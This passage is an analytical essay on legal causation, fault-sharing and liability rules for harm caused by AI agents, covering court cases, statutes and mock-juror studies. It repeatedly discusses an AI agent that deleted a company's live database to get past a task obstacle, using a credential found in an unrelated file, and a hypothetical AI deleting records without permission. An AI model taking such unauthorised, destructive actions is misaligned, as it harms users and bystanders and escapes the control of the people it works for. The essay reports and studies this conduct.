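In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Honoré argued that courts decide what caused a harm by the same principles people use outside court. One is that a voluntary human act breaks the causal chain from an earlier act to the harm. If someone drops a cigarette in the brush and a second person pours petrol on the smouldering spot, the second person caused the fire. The other is that a highly abnormal event also breaks the chain.

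Neither principle depends on how badly anyone behaved, which makes careless acts hard to classify. In *Thompson v. Fox*, a driver negligently broke someone's hip and a doctor then treated the fracture carelessly, but the court held that this did not break the causal chain. Hart and Honoré said a careless act isn't voluntary in their sense, because the doctor did not intend the harm. In *Purchase v. Seelye*, a surgeon confused an injured railway worker with another patient and operated on the wrong side of his groin. The court held that this did break the chain, and Hart and Honoré attributed that to the abnormality of the mistake.

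Knobe and Shapiro find both explanations forced. They think the obvious difference is that the surgeon's mistake was worse. They argue that, with few exceptions, the legal cause of a harm is whatever people would ordinarily call the cause, so the norm effect also operates in court. When a harm would not have happened without both the defendant's breach and a later event, the later event breaks the chain of causation only if it was more abnormal than the breach. On this view, the rifle seller lost because hiding a gun badly was no worse than selling it to a child.

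They compared their rule with the cases and examples in a standard American treatise, *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, whose authors explain the same decisions by foreseeability:

| The defendant's breach | What happened next | Did it break the chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone carelessly injures a person | A doctor treats the injury carelessly | No |
| Someone carelessly injures a person | A nurse, annoyed by the patient's manners, attacks him | Yes |
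| A town leaves a dangerous hole open | Someone carelessly forces a person into it | No |
| A town leaves a dangerous hole open | Someone deliberately pushes a person into it | Yes |
| A company leaves residue in an oil tank | Lightning strikes the tank, which explodes | No |

The first four rows fit the rule well, but the lightning does not. Lightning rarely strikes a particular tank, and an unlikely event can also make other causes seem weaker, as in the board game experiment, so the strike should break the chain. Knobe and Shapiro point out that lightning does nothing morally wrong. But when they explain why an ordinary wind doesn't break the chain, they rely on how common it is, so they seem to count rarity for the wind but not for the lightning.

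Knobe and Shapiro have to amend their rule to fit another group of cases. In one, a hotel left its safe unlocked, a burglar took a guest's jewellery, and the court held the hotel liable, although burglary is worse than forgetting to lock a safe. They suggest that some duties exist only because other people may misbehave. When someone neglects such a duty, people readily imagine the misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour no longer makes the neglect seem less of a cause. This is plausible, but they had no experiment to support it.

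### Policy, or a mistake to correct?

Many American lawyers have thought that proximate cause has little to do with causation. The legal realists explained court decisions by judges' sense of justice and social needs. One of them, Leon Green, held that judges first decide who should pay and then call that party the cause. A judge in a famous 1928 case called cutting off liability at some point "practical politics". New York once had a rule that anyone who carelessly started a fire had to pay only for the first building it burned, and the court defending the rule said openly that wider liability would ruin people. Knobe and Shapiro accept that policy decided such cases, but they regard them as exceptions, partly because courts usually admit when they are relying on policy.

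In most cases, both sides expect courts to be hard on whoever behaved worst, so a better test of the disagreement is a harm with two causes, either of which would have been enough. Suppose a railway carelessly starts a fire, which merges with a fire that was nobody's fault and would have burned the same house anyway. A judge who wanted wrongdoers to pay would hold the railway liable. But the experiments on motion detectors found that the norm effect reverses in such cases, and some courts have found the careless party not liable. Knobe and Shapiro count this as evidence for their view, but the support is only partial, because the second *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, allows courts to hold the careless party liable.

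Other critics accept that wrongdoing affects judgments of proximate cause but think it shouldn't. The legal philosopher Michael Moore calls such decisions understandable mistakes. He argues that courts already consider wrongness when they decide whether the defendant breached a duty, so considering it again under causation counts it twice. Jane Stapleton and Richard Wright want courts to separate the factual question of who contributed from the question of how far liability should extend. Knobe and Shapiro reply that wrongness affects which contributor people select as the cause, and that nobody thinks it adds physical force to an act.

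That reply explains what people do without showing that courts should do it. Their better argument is that it would be unfair to make people pay for failing to guard against extreme wrongdoing by others, which even a careful person can't be expected to plan for. A driver should leave room in case the car ahead brakes suddenly, but needn't prepare for its passengers to open fire. A court therefore has a reason to treat extreme wrongdoing as breaking the chain of causation.

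The argument doesn't justify counting a broken rule unrelated to the harm, as people did with the missing green cap. Güver and Kneer worry about this in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* because judges often tell courts to follow ordinary usage. In 1942 the English judge Lord Wright wrote that causation should be understood as "the man in the street" would understand it, and in 2014 the US Supreme Court appealed to the common understanding of causation.

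The law has a way to exclude irrelevant violations. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a tram that was breaking the speed limit. Had the tram gone more slowly, it would have been elsewhere, so the speeding was a but-for cause, but the court did not treat it as the legal cause. Under the third *Restatement of Torts*, people are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. Speeding is wrongful because it increases the risk of collisions, not the risk of being hit by a falling tree. If jurors apply this principle to an AI agent's mistake, they should ignore any violation by PocketOS that was wrongful only because of unrelated risks. But they must apply it in hindsight, when even a silly violation can make harm seem more foreseeable, as Güver and Kneer found.

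### Can an agent's choice break the chain?

PocketOS might argue that the agent's decision to delete the volume was a superseding cause. Hart and Honoré's first principle wouldn't support this argument, because an AI agent's act isn't a voluntary *human* act. Their second principle might, because they compare highly abnormal human conduct to unforeseeable behaviour by animals, and a court could treat a sufficiently strange act by an agent the same way.

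A company would have difficulty showing that the act was strange enough. American courts generally require that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, but not exactly how it came about. This rule is another explanation for the oil tank case, since leaving residue in a tank risks an explosion whatever ignites it. The rule would be met if PocketOS could have foreseen that an agent with a powerful credential might destroy data, even if it could not have predicted that the agent would search an unrelated file for a token. Given the real cases that Zhang and colleagues collected, it is hard to deny that this kind of harm was foreseeable.

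Under Knobe and Shapiro's rule, much depends on how wrong the agent's act seems. An agent that guesses instead of checking resembles the careless doctor, while one that decides on its own to rob a bank, as in Carro and Lagnado's story, is more like the vengeful nurse.

The exception for the unlocked safe could still make the user or deployer liable. A company restricts an agent's access largely because the agent may misuse it. Failing to restrict access is careless because of that risk, so it would be odd for the misuse to excuse the company. This argument is weaker against someone who had no duty to restrict access, such as a customer using an ordinary AI service as its makers recommend.

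Courts also have a practical reason to resist the defence that an AI system's choice broke the chain of causation. When a nurse attacks a patient, the patient can sue the nurse. As Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain, an AI system is not a legal person under current American law, so nobody can sue it. If its choice broke the chain for every human involved, the victim would bear the whole loss.

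### Employees who exceed their authority

Companies already pay for harm done by people who go beyond their instructions. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver overturned a rival's bus while obstructing it, which his company had forbidden its drivers to do. The company was liable because he was doing the work it employed him to do, although badly and against orders.

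Employers are usually not liable for harm an employee causes while pursuing a purpose of his own, which lawyers call a frolic. The PocketOS deletion would fairly clearly not be a frolic. The agent had no authority to delete a live database, but it did so to get past an obstacle in the task PocketOS had set it.

Causal superseding has little effect on vicarious liability. Jurors may well think that a disobedient driver caused an accident and that his employer hardly contributed, but the employer still has to pay because its liability depends on the driver's wrong, not its own.

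The analogy to an employee is incomplete, however, because an AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for a liability that the employee also has, and an AI agent has no liability of its own. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006) instead treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A victim therefore normally has to show that some person or company was careless or supplied a defective product. If every person and company involved took reasonable care, the victim might have no claim, even where an employer could be liable for the same mistake by a human employee.

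It is also unclear who the employer would be. The developer trained the agent, the deployer gave it its tools, and the user told it what to do. Courts often consider an employee's purpose when they decide whether he was on a frolic, but an AI agent's purpose is harder to establish.

The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) avoided these problems. In 2022, the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. It argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also blamed Moffatt for not following the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

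The tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including fees. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate, so it did not need to decide whether the chatbot was like an employee. But this was a small claim, and other courts do not have to follow the decision. Unlike an agent, the chatbot only gave information and took no actions, and the case did not involve a separate developer.

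### California's ban on blaming the AI

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from defending themselves by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It therefore covers developers, deployers and users. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on 1 January 2026. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill that became this law, cites Air Canada's argument as an attempt at the prohibited defence. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it.

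Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence that someone else was at fault. The Senate then amended the bill. According to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), defendants may still offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), which sponsored the bill, told the governor that the amendments had removed the opposition.

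AB 316 therefore limits but doesn't exclude judgments based on norms. A company can't escape liability by pointing to the agent's disobedience, but it can point to another company's bad design or a user's broad access token. Victims must still prove their case, which in a negligence suit includes showing that the defendant was careless.

Courts may struggle to separate the banned defence from the permitted evidence. A developer can offer evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, but much of that evidence will be about what the agent did by itself. The statute also governs only what defendants may argue. Jurors who hear that an agent ignored an order may still consider the company less of a cause, even if its lawyers never suggest it.

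### Colorado's relative fault

Colorado's new law gives norms a larger role. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), courts will divide fault between developers and deployers according to their "relative fault for the violation". Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, May 2026) noted that a pending legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

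The rule on fault covers only claims under state anti-discrimination law about "consequential decisions", which the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defines as decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. A typical case might involve an employer whose software ranks job applicants and puts older ones at the bottom. The rule would not apply to a deleted database.

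In that case, the court would have to compare what the employer and the developer each did wrong. The developer is liable only if the employer used the software in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. The developer therefore helps set the rules for the employer's use. If its manual requires a person to review every ranking and the employer skips the review, the developer can argue that the employer is at fault. Elish described a similar pattern with certified autopilots.

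A developer that advertises its software for hiring can be liable for that use even if the small print forbids it. The statute also generally voids contract terms that make the deployer cover damages for the developer's own conduct. The wording requires fault for the violation itself, so an employer's breach of an unrelated rule should not increase its share.

### Liability without carelessness

In the European Union, a victim may soon be able to hold a manufacturer liable without proving that it was careless. The Product Liability Directive (2024) counts software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect. According to the directive's preamble, if a manufacturer designs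 a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for harm the behaviour causes.

Norms still matter under the directive, because a product that is less safe than people may expect violates a norm. But once the victim has shown a defect, other people's violations matter less. A third party's misconduct does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, which rules out one effect of causal superseding. The victim's own fault can reduce that amount, so manufacturers still have a reason to blame accidents on user error. If technical complexity makes the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the victim need only show that the link is likely. The court must then presume it, unless the manufacturer can rebut it.

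The directive would not have helped PocketOS, because only individuals can claim under it, and it covers lost data only if the data was not for professional use. Someone whose agent wiped their family photographs would have a better case. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have led to renewed calls for such a law.

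In the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a related proposal, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

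If the SAFE AI Act made an unintended action enough for liability, liability would not depend on most of the judgments that the experiments measure. The rental businesses would not have to show that Anthropic had broken a rule, and Crane's carelessness with the token would not be a defence unless the final text made it one. Lawyers would argue instead over who counts as a third party and whose intention matters. The rental businesses probably would count, since they had no part in using the agent, but PocketOS might not, since it set the agent to work. If a stranger had tricked the agent into deleting the database, the stranger would have intended the deletion, but the developer and the user would not have.

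## How do mock jurors divide fault when an AI was involved?

In many American injury cases, jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault, and the court uses those percentages to calculate damages. An AI agent can't be assigned a percentage because it is not a legal person. A juror who thinks an agent was 40% at fault has to assign that 40% to a person or a company.

In an experiment reported in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested where such shares of fault go by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented lawsuits. Participants divided the fault three times: first among everyone including the AI, then without the AI, and finally with an on-screen calculator showing what each party might have to pay.

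### The neighbour's files

One of the lawsuits resembles the PocketOS deletion. Mr V, who runs an online electronics store, sets up a web server and shares it with his neighbour, Mr U, who owns a restaurant. V doesn't label whose files are whose, and he ignores two emails from the server company recommending its free backups. U gives the server password to an AI system, GenAIZ, and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning that the server also holds V's data. GenAIZ finds the server full, assumes that order and delivery records more than a week old are irrelevant, and deletes them without asking. Most of them belong to V, who loses $100,000 and sues both U and Z Inc., the company behind GenAIZ.

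In the other lawsuits, a scammer uses a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a man with a kidney condition falls ill after adding a friend's fasting advice to an AI's diet plan, and an AI repeats long passages of an unpublished novel to strangers. Nguyen and colleagues call Z Inc. the "deployer" throughout, although it also built the system, so their results can't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer such as Anthropic and a separate deployer such as Anysphere. The researchers expect such companies to settle their shares by contract.

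Before the first lawsuit, participants learned that conduct counts as fault only if it was careless, passes the but-for test and made that kind of harm foreseeable. They practised on a case in which a pensioner forges his parents' will and later loses money to identity theft. The forgery is wrong but has nothing to do with the theft, so it doesn't count as fault. This is sensible training for jurors, but it trained these participants to avoid the mistake that Güver and Kneer's participants made with the green cap. Jurors who get less careful instructions may do worse.

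Participants also said whether each party had contributed to the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. These answers predicted which party would get more fault much better than they predicted how much each would get. When there was a stronger case against one party than another (for example, it should have and could have prevented the harm, while the other only could have), participants gave it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the percentages were shuffled at random. When two parties had identical answers, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. A lawyer could probably guess from the facts which party will get the most fault, but not whether its share will be 45% or 65%, a difference that can be worth a lot of money.

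In the server case, once participants could no longer blame the AI, they gave V an average of 41% of the fault for losing his own data. Crane's critics kept bringing up his backups, presumably because they also thought he was partly at fault.

### Where the AI's share goes

When participants could still blame the AI, 36% gave it some fault in at least one of their two lawsuits. Participants blamed it in 37% of judgments about the server and 40% about the novel, but only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet. This pattern makes sense because GenAIZ deleted files without permission in the server case, whereas in the diet case it told anyone with a kidney condition to see a doctor first.

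These figures are low compared with those from the bank story, in which people rated the AI's blame at over 70 out of 100 when it chose the crime. But Carro and Lagnado asked about blame, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about legal fault, which they had just defined for participants. Most people may be willing to blame an AI but not to find it legally at fault, as Samland and Waldmann would expect.

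Participants who blamed the AI disagreed about how separate it was from its maker. One assigned GenAIZ 65% of the fault for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame Z Inc. separately. Another assigned it 35% but thought it could delete files only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

Participants' blame of the AI correlated only weakly with how far they thought AI systems could plan and control themselves (0.12) or feel pain or pleasure (0.11), and neither correlation differed reliably from zero. This doesn't contradict Joo's finding that a more humanlike AI attracts more blame, because Nguyen and colleagues asked about the chatbots participants use in daily life and did not vary how human GenAIZ seemed. Two thirds of participants also gave the lowest possible answer to both questions about feelings, which left little variation to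 correlate with blame.

Participants then learned that the AI could not bear legal fault, and they had to divide 100% of the fault among the victim, Z Inc. and the user. Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" if the AI's share ends up with the victim or the user, and they measure this in two ways.

Three participants in the case about the novel had started with the same division: 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. If the deployer ought to answer for its AI, it should take the whole 15%, which gives 10, 55 and 35. By this absolute measure, anything the victim or user gains is leakage. Alternatively, the three remaining parties might keep the same proportions as before. Each share is then divided by 0.85, which gives about 12, 47 and 41, and only a gain beyond those figures is leakage. The three participants went on to give these answers:

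| New division (victim / deployer / user) | Leakage, absolute measure | Leakage, proportional measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | None | None |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | 8 points | None |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | 25 points | 17 points |

Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 judgments. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of them (73%): to the user in 31, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. The proportional measure excludes two judgments in which participants had put all the fault on the AI. By that measure, blame leaked in 26 of the remaining 95 (27%).

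The first figure depends on a view about what jurors ought to do. The second juror in the table never changed their mind about the relative fault of the victim, the deployer and the user, yet counts as leaking blame because they didn't treat the deployer as answerable for its AI. There are decent arguments for holding the deployer answerable, since an employer pays for its employee's wrongs and a manufacturer can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers, but nobody told participants to treat Z Inc. as either. When a party at fault is bankrupt or immune from being sued, American courts that divide up its share usually do so in proportion to the other parties' fault. Jurors who did the same with the AI's share were hardly unfair to anyone.

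The 27% is better evidence that people changed their minds, but it may still be too high. Every participant learned that the AI couldn't bear fault, so there was no comparison group that divided the fault a second time without learning this. Some participants may have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI. Nguyen and colleagues ignored very small changes and reminded participants of their earlier answers, which should have reduced this noise but can't have eliminated it.

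Not everyone let the company off. One participant wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

### What a percentage is worth

The amount a victim loses to leakage depends on how the state converts fault into damages. Under *comparative negligence*, the court deducts the victim's share. If the loss is $100,000 and the victim is 10% at fault, the others owe $90,000 between them. A few states keep an older rule, *contributory negligence*, under which a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. Others use a compromise that bars victims from recovering only once their share reaches 50% or 51%.

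A second set of rules divides the debt among the defendants. Under *proportionate liability*, each defendant pays only its own share, so the victim goes without the share of any defendant that has no money. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect everything the defendants owe from any defendant even slightly at fault, and that defendant has to try to recover the rest from the others. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with most of the fault.

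Suppose that the user has no money, as may well be true of someone who runs a small restaurant. The three jurors' answers would then be worth the following to a victim who lost $100,000, under comparative negligence:

| Division (victim / deployer / user) | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability | Joint and several, only at 51% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
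| 12 / 47 / 41 | $47,000 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Under proportionate liability, what the victim receives differs by $8,000 between the first two jurors. In a state with the 51% threshold, the difference is $43,000, even though the two jurors started with identical views and disagree only about what to do with the AI's 15%. Joint and several liability almost removes the difference, because it no longer matters much whether jurors blame the deployer or the user. It doesn't offset blame assigned to the victim, so the third juror's victim still gets the least.

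### Telling jurors the rule

Jurors who know about such thresholds might adjust their percentages to get the result they want. Best and Donohue (2012) found signs of this in real verdicts, since juries were less likely to put more than half of the fault on the victim in states where doing so would leave the victim with nothing. But states differ in other ways too, so Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment. Before the last round, they taught a random third of participants the two rules without thresholds (comparative negligence and proportionate liability). The others learned one of these rules and one rule with a threshold.

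Learning a threshold rule made people slightly more likely to end up on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim, by 3.9 percentage points for the four rules combined (plausible range 0.3 to 7.6). None of the four rules had a reliable effect by itself. Participants who had learned a rule moved across its threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments.

The few mock jurors who moved their percentages across a threshold never mentioned the money. One raised the deployer's share in the case about the novel from 10% to the threshold of 51%, after assuming, with no basis in the story, that Z Inc. had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe. Another lowered V's share in the server case from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to recover something, and gave almost the same explanation as before. These people may have deliberately picked numbers to get the outcome they wanted, or they may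 have persuaded themselves that the new numbers were right, as Alicke thinks people do when they want to blame someone.

The small effect is only partly reassuring. Many participants had no reason to cross a threshold because they were either far from it or already on the side that favored the victim. Under contributory negligence, for example, only 23% of judgments had given the victim a share of fault small enough for a sympathetic juror to drop easily to zero. The study also didn't tell participants whether the user could pay, and a juror is most tempted to make a rich company liable for everything when the other defendant can't pay. Courts often keep such information from juries too, but real jurors can guess that a restaurant owner has less money than an AI company.

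The participants also differed from a jury in some ways. All had at least a bachelor's degree and long experience of online studies, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. Each participant read one paragraph about each case and decided alone. A real juror who wants to assign 65% of the fault to the software has to defend that figure to the other jurors. The experiment can't show whether that juror would persuade the others or be talked out of it.

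### Should one careless party owe everything?

Nguyen and colleagues propose that American states adopt joint and several liability for harm that a generative AI system helps cause, when two or more parties deployed or used it without reasonable care. A victim could then collect from the company even if jurors had moved some of the AI's blame to a user with no money. Nevada and Oregon set a precedent by keeping joint and several liability for spills of hazardous substances, although they generally make each careless defendant pay only its own share. The EU's product liability directive also makes companies jointly liable for the same damage.

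The proposal would work as the table above suggests, but the main reason for states to adopt it would be that a careless company is better able than an innocent victim to bear the risk that the user can't pay. People have long argued about who should bear that risk in cases without any AI. Blame leakage is a weaker argument for the proposal. By the proportional measure, blame leaked to the user in only 16 of 95 judgments. The victim's main problem in the table is that the user is broke, which would be true even if nobody had blamed the AI.

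Joint and several liability also does nothing about leakage to the victim alone, which occurred in 24% of the AI-blaming judgments. It doesn't help either if jurors decide that the company wasn't careless at all, like the participant who put 65% of the fault on GenAIZ and none on Z Inc. In that case, the victim would need something closer to vicarious liability, which would automatically add the AI's share to the company's.

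The rule might also make the wrong party pay. It covers careless users as well as deployers, so a hospital that was 5% at fault for how it used a start-up's agent could owe nearly the whole loss if the start-up went bankrupt. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the burden on small AI companies, but the risk to users with money deserves as much attention.

Their evidence is a fairly good answer to the objection that jurors would invent some fault for an innocent company to make it pay. In the kidnapping and diet cases, most participants who learned about joint and several liability had given the company no fault, and giving it 1% would have made it liable for everything the victim could claim. Very few of them raised their figure, and the estimated increase was 0.6 points, although the data are compatible with one as large as 7.5.

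### Doctors who overrule an AI

Juror studies in medicine look more closely at the user, a doctor who can accept or reject an AI's recommendation. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read about a doctor who received an AI recommendation for either standard or non-standard treatment and either followed or rejected it. The patient was harmed in every version.

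Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that doctors reduced their risk of liability by accepting an AI's advice to give standard care. Doctors who rejected advice to give *non-standard* care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar protection. Jurors therefore weren't considering only normal medical practice, which would have made standard care safer in both cases.

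Jurors seem to have considered two norms, that doctors should do what doctors normally do and that they shouldn't ignore the AI. A doctor who rejects an AI's advice to give standard care breaks both. When the AI recommends something unusual, the doctor has to break one of them, and jurors apparently thought neither choice was clearly better. An AI's recommendation can therefore help set what counts as normal, which complicates predictions based on the norm effect.

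Michael Bernstein and colleagues found that mock jurors can be more likely to side against a radiologist who disagrees with an AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their experiment, in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one of the two cases, the radiologist missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it.

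The AI's finding makes it very easy to imagine the radiologist catching the bleed, since the radiologist only had to agree. The finding also shows that the bleed was visible, so a careful radiologist might well have seen it. Jurors who count this against the radiologist are not obviously making a mistake, unless they forget that the same program might flag bleeds in many healthy brains.

Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong helped the radiologists. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third once participants knew the AI's false omission rate, which is how often a scan it marks as clear is actually abnormal. Bernstein thinks people see AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to doctors who contradict it once they know it makes errors. That can't fully explain this result, because this radiologist agreed with the AI. If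 the rate was low, jurors may have reasoned that a bleed the AI missed must have been hard to see.

The order of work also matters. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later study by some of the same researchers. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found against a radiologist who read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. Someone who supervises an AI agent might get similar credit for looking at a problem before reading the agent's proposed fix. Jurors could treat a user who overrides an agent's warning and loses data like the radiologist who ignored the AI's finding.

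### A real jury: *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla (Reuters, *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash*, 2025).

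The jurors set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed its third, about $42.6 million. McGee owed nothing under the verdict because he had already settled and wasn't a defendant, but the jury could still assign him fault. It could not assign fault to Autopilot. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed the other $86 million, minus any credit for McGee's settlement.

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. This brought Tesla's share of the total damages to about three quarters, although the jury had assigned it only a third of the fault. The fault shares alone therefore understate how severely the jury treated the company.

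Both sides could point to norm violations. McGee was speeding, had taken his eyes off the road, and had ignored Tesla's warnings to pay attention. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the victims' lawyers argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to check that they were watching the road, and gave the system a misleading name.

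The two sides also wanted the jury to compare the Model S with different cars. Tesla's supporters still say that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, particularly since McGee had his foot on the accelerator. The victims' lawyers compared the Model S with the car Tesla could have built. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features the lawyers said the Model S lacked: a block on using Autopilot in that area, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber objects that none of these was normal at the time, but the jury evidently didn't think meeting that standard was enough.

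The 67–33 split can't confirm Awad and Levine's finding that people blame a human driver more than a machine when both make mistakes, because McGee's mistakes may have been worse than the car's. It also isn't directly comparable with the mock verdicts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), another group supporting Tesla, notes that the victims' lawyers tried the case entirely on strict liability, so the jurors had to decide whether the car was defective, while Nguyen and colleagues asked participants who had been careless. The victims were also bystanders who had done nothing wrong, so none of the blame could shift to them.

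That last difference matters for AI agents because the people they harm are often their users. Marquette University Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that a driver with 67% of the fault would collect nothing in most states. If Crane sued Cursor or Railway for negligence and a jury put most of the fault on him, he could also collect nothing.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). She had already sanctioned Tesla over crash data. Tesla had told the victims' lawyers that the data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July,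 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million.

The Washington Legal Foundation wants the court to remove the punitive damages altogether, partly because the jury assigned most of the fault (67%) to McGee. This legal argument relies on causal superseding, since it treats McGee's larger share of the fault as a reason not to punish Tesla for its own conduct. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

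## What do these judgments do to safety incentives?

Companies spend money on preventing accidents partly because accidents cost them money, and how much an accident costs a company depends on how much of the blame the company gets. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) models how liability rules affect this spending. In the model, people take a precaution if it costs less than the losses they expect it to save them, and they ignore losses that fall on someone else.

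Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of wiping a customer's records, which would cost $1,000,000. The average loss is then $20,000 a year. For $6,000 a year, the developer could add a confirmation step that halves the chance. The step prevents an average of $10,000 in losses a year, so it is worth adding. But if the developer pays a fixed share of any loss, it saves only that share of the $10,000, so it will add the step only if its share is above 60%.

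A smaller share is enough if the step also frees the developer from liability, perhaps because a court would then find that it took reasonable care. Without the step, the developer expects to pay its share of $20,000. With the step, it pays no damages, so it will add the step if its share is above 30%.

Under fixed shares, a small shift in blame can lead a developer to leave out a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs the developer $6,000 a year and reduces average losses by $10,000 a year. Jurors think the developer is 50% at fault, the user 35% and the AI 15%. If the developer has to answer for its AI, it pays 65% of losses. The safeguard then saves the developer $6,500 a year, so the developer adds it. If the jurors instead divide the AI's 15% in proportion to the other two shares, the developer pays about 59%. The safeguard would then save the developer only about $5,900 a year,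 so the developer leaves it out. Dividing the AI's share this way is not unreasonable, but it makes average losses $10,000 a year higher.

### Getting both sides to take care

If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would add the confirmation step, but the user would have no financial reason to be careful. Suppose the user could spend $1,000 a year to keep live passwords where the agent can't find them, and that this would cut the risk by a quarter whatever the developer does.

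| Who takes care | Yearly chance of loss | Average loss | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2% | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| User only | 1.5% | $15,000 | $1,000 | $16,000 |
| Developer only | 1% | $10,000 | $6,000 | $16,000 |
| Both | 0.75% | $7,500 | $7,000 | $14,500 |

Total cost is lowest when both the user and the developer take care, but no fixed division of the loss will make both do so. If the user is careful, the developer's step prevents only $7,500 of losses, so the developer saves money by taking it only if they bear more than 80% of the loss. If the developer is careful, the user's precaution prevents $2,500, so the user must bear more than 40%. No division can meet both conditions, because the two shares would add up to more than 120%.

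A rule that depends on what each party did can give both parties reason to take precautions even when a fixed division of the loss does not. Suppose the developer pays the whole loss if it left out the step and nothing if it included it. The developer will spend $6,000 on the step to avoid an expected bill of at least $15,000. The user then bears whatever losses remain, and will spend $1,000 to save $2,500. Shavell finds the same for negligence law, which gives both drivers and pedestrians reason to take due care.

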